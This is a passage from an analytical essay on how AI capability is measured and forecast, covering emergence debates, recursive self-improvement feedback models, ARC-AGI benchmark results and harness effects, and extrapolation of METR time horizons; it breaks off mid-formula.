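Many internal jumps can also add up to a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most often used skills first. To see how this works, suppose that the use of the *k*th skill is proportional to 1/*k*². After the network has learned *n* skills, its remaining error is proportional to

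1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + …

which is close to 1/*n*. The sum is 0.095 after 10 skills, 0.049 after 20 and 0.025 after 40, so each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the error. The researchers found tentative evidence of a similar pattern in language models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that split a language model's average error by type of example and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

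A straight line on the ECI is therefore compatible with sudden changes inside the models, but those changes need not include one decisive threshold. If knowledge consists of many small all-or-nothing skills, general ability could still come in degrees, depending on how many of them a system has.

### Jumps in the score

The debate about jumps moved to test scores in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. On a typical chart, models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples.

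In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model gets credit for a 50-step task only if every step is right. If its chance of getting each step right is *p*, its chance of getting credit is *p*<sup>50</sup>.

| Success per step | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 36.4% | 60.5% |

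Success per step rises by only nine percentage points, but success on the whole task rises from nearly zero to about 60%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that this kind of curve looks even more like a jump when researchers have tested only a few models.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors made the argument mathematically and then replotted published results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer. Most of the curves became smooth. Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models.

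They also searched for emergence across BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that most of its scoring rules showed none. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions their criterion. The criterion divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the median gain from one model to the next, and counts an ability as emergent only if the result is above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, despite the obvious leap at the end. The six results in the table above, the textbook example of an apparent jump, get about 7 and would also fail. The survey also disputes that continuous measures remove every jump, and names wrap-around arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet among the exceptions.

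The smooth curve isn't necessarily the true one. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, but it cuts errors tenfold and raises the average number of steps before the first mistake from 9 to 99. Lewis's objection to the popular measures of progress applies here too, so the data don't show whether ability rose gradually or steeply.

Some patterns don't depend on the choice of scale, though. Changing the scale continuously while keeping scores in the same order can make any steep slope gentler, but it can't remove a complete break or a flat stretch. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a flat stretch. It follows models through training and scores them on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions by accuracy, by the probability assigned to the right answer, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared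 errors in the probabilities for all the options. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and a model that gives the right one 70% and the others 10% each gets 0.12. By all three measures, models began to improve only after their error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. But a model may learn a lot about chemistry before it knows enough to prefer the right answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question, and none of the three measures would detect that progress.

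*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looks for jumps by training the same model many times from different random starting points. The researchers tested the models on adding longer numbers than those used in training, and the results fell into two clusters, with few in between. To check whether strict marking had caused this, they switched to a continuous measure, the model's error on the worst single digit or symbol of its answer, and the clusters remained. If larger models land in the better cluster more often, average performance could rise smoothly with size even though each model either learns the skill or doesn't. A company that trains only one model of each size would see a jump at a size that depended partly on luck.

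Jumps in scores give less support to the threshold view than they seem to. Under item response theory, which treats ability as a single quantity, scores on a benchmark with high discrimination should rise sharply as models reach its level of difficulty. If ability is a profile, a jump may affect only one part of it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the debate is also about what counts as mastering a task. An employer who needs all 50 steps of a task done correctly has little use for a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time but may have a lot of use for one that succeeds 60% of the time, whether or not anything changed suddenly inside the model.

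### Jumps in the effects

Ability can also rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly, if those effects feed back on themselves. Suppose an improvement in AI of size 1 helps researchers make a further improvement of size *r*, which in turn leads to one of size *r*², and so on. When *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is 1, every term equals 1 and the sum has no limit. When *r* is above 1, each improvement is larger than the one before. A nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold, which physicists call criticality.

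Nobody would notice the crossing at first, because the first ten terms add up to 9.6 when *r* is 0.99 and 10.5 when it is 1.01. The totals diverge widely only after a hundred terms or more, which would take a very long time if each term is a new generation of models. The sum also becomes large well before *r* reaches 1, so strong feedback could matter a great deal even with no threshold nearby.

AI improving AI is often called recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026) warns that people define the term very differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), avoid the term and ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. Suppose making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of further improvements by *E*%. Growth gradually slows if *E* is below 1, speeds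 up by itself if *E* is above 1, and is exponential only if *E* is exactly 1. In this model, steady exponential progress therefore normally requires growing inputs from outside.

To estimate how close AI is to that point, they rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They set the last number at 6.5, the rise in the ECI when training computation grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms help as much as extra computation does. The middle number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

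Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But these are all averages, and the latest points may well be worth more than the early ones.

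The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also cites tenfold yearly progress in algorithms across all stages of development. With everything else unchanged, that rate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the figure of 6.5 comes from comparing different models, and it may be too high if models trained with more computation also tend to have better algorithms. Comparisons within the LLaMA families, where the training method is fixed, imply about 4 ECI points, which would raise the threshold to 25%. The evidence suggests that AI is below the threshold, but not strongly enough to be confident.

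The developers' other figures are even harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code its engineers merge each day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code isn't the same as more research progress, and writing code is only part of the work. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This comes closer to measuring the ability the loop depends on, but it doesn't show how much faster the next model arrives. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it won't inevitably become able to.

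METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier pace doesn't settle the matter either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplifying growth. He defines a number like *r*,

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

where *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives until the next model, and *σ* is how much harder research becomes. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 20%, half of the gain survives, and research becomes 8% harder. *R* is then 1.25, and the gains amplify. If slow human review cuts the surviving share to 30%, *R* falls to 0.75 with exactly the same AI models. The threshold therefore doesn't sit at any particular level of ability. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or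 buying more computing power speeds up progress without changing *R*, so a doubled pace could come from money alone.

Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined *R* is 1.1. But the time needed to build each new model limits how fast the gains can grow. With an *R* of 1.5 and six months between models, the gains could double no faster than about every ten months.

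Self-amplifying growth can also end. Burtsev expects *R* to fall again as a line of research runs out of easy discoveries, unless a new idea opens up more. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double that efficiency. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, because adding more AI agents also brings more loss and repetition.

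A threshold in effects fits the view that ability is a quantity. It supports Ruthenis's view less, because he predicts an abrupt change from a new kind of mind, and feedback could produce a similar change without one. Most of the argument that ability can only be ranked doesn't count against such a threshold either. In the product above, the ECI appears once as "effort per point" and once as "points from better algorithms", so the size of a point cancels out, leaving the amount by which research effort increases when algorithms improve. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect whether the feedback passes the threshold, though it does affect whether *ability* then accelerates.

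If ability is a profile, it matters which abilities the loop improves. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that make algorithms more efficient from the broad ones that most other work requires. Only the narrow skills have to feed back into research. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while its ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings improves slowly or not at all.

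## Tests of learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A program can play chess better than anyone and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Such a test might also help settle whether machines lack general intelligence altogether or have some of it.

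### Chollet's definition

Besides skill itself, Chollet counts three things. Prior knowledge is what a system has before it meets a task. Experience is the practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from the ones it practised on. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, the definition is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

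If two systems become equally good at a task, but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, the one that needed more counts as a tenth as intelligent on that task. A task that only requires repeating what the system practised adds nothing to its measured intelligence, because the task's generalisation difficulty is zero. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees and has a true zero.

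Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure, however, because it defines information by the length of the shortest computer program that performs a task, and no general method exists for finding that program. So he built a test in which prior knowledge, experience and difficulty should be roughly equal for everyone who takes it. Differences in score should then reflect differences in intelligence.

### The grid puzzles

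That test is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas people have without schooling, such as that objects stay in one piece or that shapes can be symmetrical. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

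According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles in 2020 by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with a method that adjusts a neural network on the examples in each puzzle before answering. Ordinary language models scored poorly even as they grew larger, and still did in March 2026. Commercial models made their breakthrough in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer.

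ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet runs with Mike Knoop and others, wrote that its benchmark had identified "the exact moment" when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. Chollet wrote in January 2025 that passing the test meant a system had more than zero fluid intelligence, but that it gave little indication of how much. Ruthenis had put language models at zero in 2023. Chollet combines a threshold with a quantity, since a system must first have more than zero fluid intelligence and can then have different amounts of it.

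The score alone can't show when a system first has any fluid intelligence. The 2020 search program solved a fifth of the puzzles, and hardly anyone would say it had any. Chollet can say that o3 had some and the search program had none only by relying on a view of how each found its answers.

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the first set of puzzles but harder rules. People take about 30 seconds to do a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds to do one from the second. ARC Prize tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people and describes them as 100% solvable. According to AI Engineer, this means that people could solve every puzzle, not that every person solved them all.

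### An argument about scores near zero

A few weeks later, people on an internet forum argued about what the first ARC-AGI-2 scores meant. One writer, who had predicted that AGI would not be imminent by 2030, listed seven OpenAI models from GPT-2 to o3-mini at 0.0% each and said that a chart of these results would be mostly a flat line. An opponent pointed out that o1 had scored 0.8% and o3, about a year later, 4%. That is roughly two doublings a year, which is what the early part of an exponential looks like. The opponent also cautioned against forecasting from so few points.

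Extending the flat line by a year gives a forecast of 4%, and two more doublings give 16%. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches v3 interactive benchmark and 10k agent contest* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI reached 16% in July 2025, after three months rather than the forecast twelve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2025) reports that by December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and software that repeatedly revised the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%. In February 2026, ten months after the argument, ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6%. The doubling forecast was closer than the flat one, but still too low by a factor of five.

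The test was too small to support either side's reading. eWeek reports that the set used to test commercial models has 120 puzzles, so 0.8% is about one puzzle and 4% is about five. A model that solves one of 120 puzzles could plausibly have a true success rate from 0.02% to 4.6%, and one that solves five could have a rate from 1.4% to 9.5%. Because these ranges overlap, the results are only weak evidence that o3 was better than o1, and even weaker evidence that it was five times better.

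The flat line was no more informative, because a score can't go below zero and a model that narrowly misses every puzzle gets the same score as GPT-2. Another participant added that new benchmarks are designed so that scores start low.

A percentage also can't keep doubling, because two doublings a year would take 4% to 16%, then 64%, then 256%. Forecasters often avoid this by using log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which item response theory uses to turn scores into ability.

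| | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | −4.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 4% | −3.2 |
| xAI, July 2025 | 16% | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| Best verified score, February 2026 | 84.6% | +1.7 |

From o1 to o3 the log-odds rose by 1.6. A second rise of that size would have given about 18%, so a log-odds forecast made in April 2025 would have been nearly the same as one made by counting doublings, because the two methods differ little when scores are low. Log-odds do keep the forecast below 100%, and they make it much clearer how little anyone knew. A score of 0.0% becomes minus infinity, so GPT-4 has no place on the scale. The plausible range for one success in 120 covers 5.4 units, more than the whole climb from 4% to 84.6%.

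The best guess in the discussion came from someone who used no formula. This person thought models might be about to "grok" the puzzles and could reach very high scores within a generation or two, as had happened on other benchmarks. Scores rose steeply, though several models had intermediate scores.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster than general progress would suggest. With the slope that Epoch AI estimated for ARC-AGI, a rise of 4.9 log-odds requires a gain of about 23 points on the ECI, or 20 months of progress at the recent rate. The scores rose that much in ten months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 may increase more with each ECI point than Epoch's slope implies. Or models may have improved faster at these puzzles than at other things, as we would expect if developers had trained them on similar puzzles.

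### Training towards the test

ARC Prize has some evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was trained on ARC-AGI data. The test prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. ARC Prize concludes that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model's training data.

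Besides showing a model the published puzzles, developers can have it invent new ones in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, little in the private test would be unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both sets of grid puzzles, intentionally or not. In Chollet's formula, such training adds experience and lowers generalisation difficulty, so a score of 84.6% indicates less intelligence than it would without the training.

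How much less is unclear. The colour code shows that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, which isn't surprising when 1,000 training puzzles are public, but it doesn't show how many points this added. ARC Prize still considers the gains meaningful. It thinks reasoning models can adapt to new problems, but only in subjects that their training covered well and where a program can check the answers. It says human reasoning isn't limited by knowledge of a subject in this way, but that overstates the contrast, since people also reason better about things they know.

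### Games without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are designed to work differently. Each game has several levels and appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

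The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that an AI system completes, it gets

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level on their first attempt. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point ARC Prize generally stops the run. An unfinished level scores zero. Beating the human figure earns a little extra, up to a cap, which can make up for slower levels. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. A system that finishes three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 25% × 6/15, or 10%.

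ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise wasted actions. This is reasonable, but it makes less efficient systems appear further behind people. A system that finishes every level with three times as many actions as people scores 11%, and would score 33% without the squaring.

ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." But ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. Anyone who gave up partway or needed more actions than the median would score less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

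Some of the difficulty for machines lay in reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer actions than it did. The imitations are crude, since some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the 0.4% score evidently didn't mean the model was almost unable to discover the rules of a new game.

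### Two scores on one day

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test. The score puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had completed a Pokémon game, so they examined the **harness**, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

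OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and summarised old material when space ran out, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its notes, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize gives the results for each reasoning level that users can select in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

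| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures are the highest in each column. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. On the Standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

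The Astra score comparable to Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%. Many news reports used Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW admits that it did too. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a large gain in a short time, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in between.

Which score is right depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it puts them all under the same conditions, which it thinks a future AGI should be able to handle. The higher figure is probably more useful for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, so the settings aren't tricks specific to these games.

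Other harnesses do contain tricks. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so much of the first result came from the researchers' own intelligence. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5, but the figure comes from the product's developer.

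OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the next day that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score would be only a tenth of a point above the earlier model's if it was measured on the Provider Adapter, but a major advance if it was measured on the Standard harness.

### What the results mean for the threshold view

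On the Provider Adapter, with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from AI even once AI could finish the games.

This makes Astra more efficient than people only if we start counting when the game begins. Chollet's formula also divides by prior knowledge, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But people start with what evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to measure the two in the same units. People still cost much less. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it, while Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each.

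Ruthenis's version of the threshold view is consistent with these results, since he had already ruled out new board games as proof. He could say that Astra has a routine for each of the games' few basic ideas about objects, space, motion and other agents, and combines these routines. But anyone who treats the earlier scores near zero as evidence that machines lacked the ability can't also give this answer. They have to count the later success as evidence against the threshold view.

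ARC Prize saw something like a threshold within single games. It describes the pattern in the strongest models as "more binary-like", because a model may make no progress until it learns how a game works, and then it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The overall score still rises by degrees as a model learns how more of the games work, as with the small all-or-nothing skills that Michaud and colleagues proposed.

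ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do and a real advance towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI's ability to improve itself. Chollet and his colleagues define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 games cover very little of that.

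ARC-AGI's designers also describe the gap between AI and people as a moving target, since they design each new test around what the latest models can't do. Scores on the next test will therefore probably also start near zero, and those first scores will be a poor measure of the remaining gap. How long each test lasts may be more informative, because months don't depend on anyone's scoring rule. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to 84.6% in eleven months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six, although part of the ARC-AGI-3 rise came from the change of harness.

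## Extrapolating a trend to human level

Forecasters of ARC-AGI-2 scores in April 2025 knew that the scale ended at 100%, but someone who extends METR's time horizons or the ECI to human-level AI has to choose an endpoint. Such a forecast needs a measure of ability, a curve that projects it into the future, and an arrival value, the level at which the forecaster will say that the event has happened. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario from April 2025, handles the last two separately. It first estimates the time horizon an AI would need to be a superhuman programmer, and then when AI will reach it.

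An extrapolation depends on a measure, a fitted curve and a value chosen to represent human level, and any of these can be wrong while the others are right. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's 50% horizon with the task length at which models and people succeed equally often, the measure that gave Claude 444 billion minutes. That length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. A trend can also depart from its curve after years of fitting it well. Finally, a model could reach the chosen value on schedule but be unable to do the job that value was meant to represent.

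### What a wrong arrival value costs

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the top of the range that METR considers reliable, and horizons double every *d* months. The time needed to reach a horizon of *V* hours is

months = *d* · log<sub>2</sub>(*V* / 16)

A work-month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months. The last column of the table covers the case where horizons instead grow linearly at their present rate, which is 2.8 hours a month if the current doubling time is four months.

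| Arrival value | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Constant gain of 2.8 hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 14 months | 24 months | 4.5 years |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 28 months | 49 months | 60 years |
| 250,000 hours (125 work-years) | 56 months | 98 months | 7,500 years |

The highest value is about 1,500 times the lowest. Using one when the other is correct shifts the forecast by three and a half years if horizons double every four months, and by more than 7,000 years if they grow by a constant amount. Constant growth is an extreme case, but a ceiling would be worse, because horizons that levelled off at 1,000 hours would pass a work-month but never reach a work-year.

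If growth is faster than exponential, the arrival value matters even less. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches the three values after 12, 21 and 31 months, and becomes infinite after 40 months, since 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. But the forecast is now very sensitive to the 10% figure. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months.

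These dates are the same whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to the ECI. If the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, going from 16 hours to 2,000 requires a rise of 35 points, which takes 28 months at 15 points a year. The choice of scale matters earlier, when a forecaster decides which line to extend.

### Why the curves look alike at first

An S-shaped curve with a ceiling *K* has the form

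*h* = *K* · *e*<sup>*z*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*z*</sup>)

where *z* rises steadily with time. Early on, *e*<sup>*z*</sup> is tiny and the curve is almost the same as the exponential *K* · *e*<sup>*z*</sup>. Dividing one by the other shows that the S-curve is lower by the fraction *h* / *K*. It is 1% lower when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, 10% lower at 10% and 50% lower at the halfway point. The halfway point is also the inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Even there, the exponential is only one doubling ahead. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings, so a forecaster could be at the inflection point and have no way of telling.

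Faster-than-exponential growth is also hard to spot. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, five doublings take about 16 months, but a constant doubling time of a little over three months would give the same total. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* forecasts that horizons will reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth is exponential, but between July 2028 and March 2032 if the curve keeps steepening (95% intervals).

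### The S-curve of February 2026

METR had also tried an S-curve and found its inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's publication.

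An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling is probably no higher than about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't in the researchers' data, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on METR's newer tasks. The switch to newer tasks can't explain the difference, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%. So this curve was wrong about the near future, though a plateau could still come at a higher level. The researchers had said they were only trying to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous one of their own.

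Ge and colleagues' curve had an average squared error of 27 on the old data, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. It typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, while METR's curve missed by about 18. But they fitted their curve to horizons in minutes, while METR fits to the logarithms of horizons. In minutes, overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold is an error of about 3 minutes, while a 10% error for GPT-5 is 14 minutes. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on those from 2019 to 2023. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors isn't fair, because the two methods minimise different errors.

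They also propose a more interesting model, which separates a language model's basic ability from what it gains by learning to reason at length:

*h* = *A* · base · (1 + *B* · reasoning)

Here *A* and *B* are constants, "base" and "reasoning" each follow their own S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't have this training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Because the two multiply, one can drive growth as the other levels off, and the total can look exponential throughout. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last curve levels off. In their view, anyone who extends METR's trend is assuming that developers will keep finding new methods as important as reasoning. They think this may happen, since AI has had many breakthroughs in the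 past decade, but isn't guaranteed.

The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's measurements stopped being reliable at just that point, so horizons can't yet show whether reasoning has levelled off. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML changes the title to a statement, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and still claims that the inflection point has passed.

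### The horizon that would mark an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's 80% horizons and a guess at the horizon an automated coder would have. It also accounts for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for doublings that become easier as horizons grow.

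Nobody has measured the horizon at which AI would reach human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered in December 2025 whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, or about ten more doublings. This makes the predicted arrival about 41 months later if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 72 months later if it doubles every seven.

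In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his arrival value from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. But the group also added new models, switched to METR's newer tasks and shortened its estimates of the current doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4. It didn't report how much each change contributed to the shift.

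A simple exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so three work-years are 12.3 doublings away. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half brings the arrival date forward by 18 months, and then lowering the arrival value to one year brings it forward by another 6. The forecasters' model isn't a simple exponential, but the new doubling time probably mattered more than the new arrival value. It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to learn from Opus 4.6 what a model with a given horizon can do in practice. But when a forecaster lowers the arrival value because a new model is impressive, the forecast depends partly on their judgement of that model and not only on METR's trend.

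The shape of the curve matters more than either. The AI Futures Project expects faster-than-exponential growth because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. METR considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply the trend will steepen. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much easier each doubling gets, and Thomas Kwa found that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports a similar test for superintelligence, which arrives in July 2034 under the default settings, where each doubling takes 8% less progress than the last, and after 2045 if every doubling takes the same amount.

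Kwa therefore built a forecast without time horizons, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters instead of 33. The share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute *E*:

*f* = σ(*v*(ln *E* − ln *E*<sub>½</sub>))

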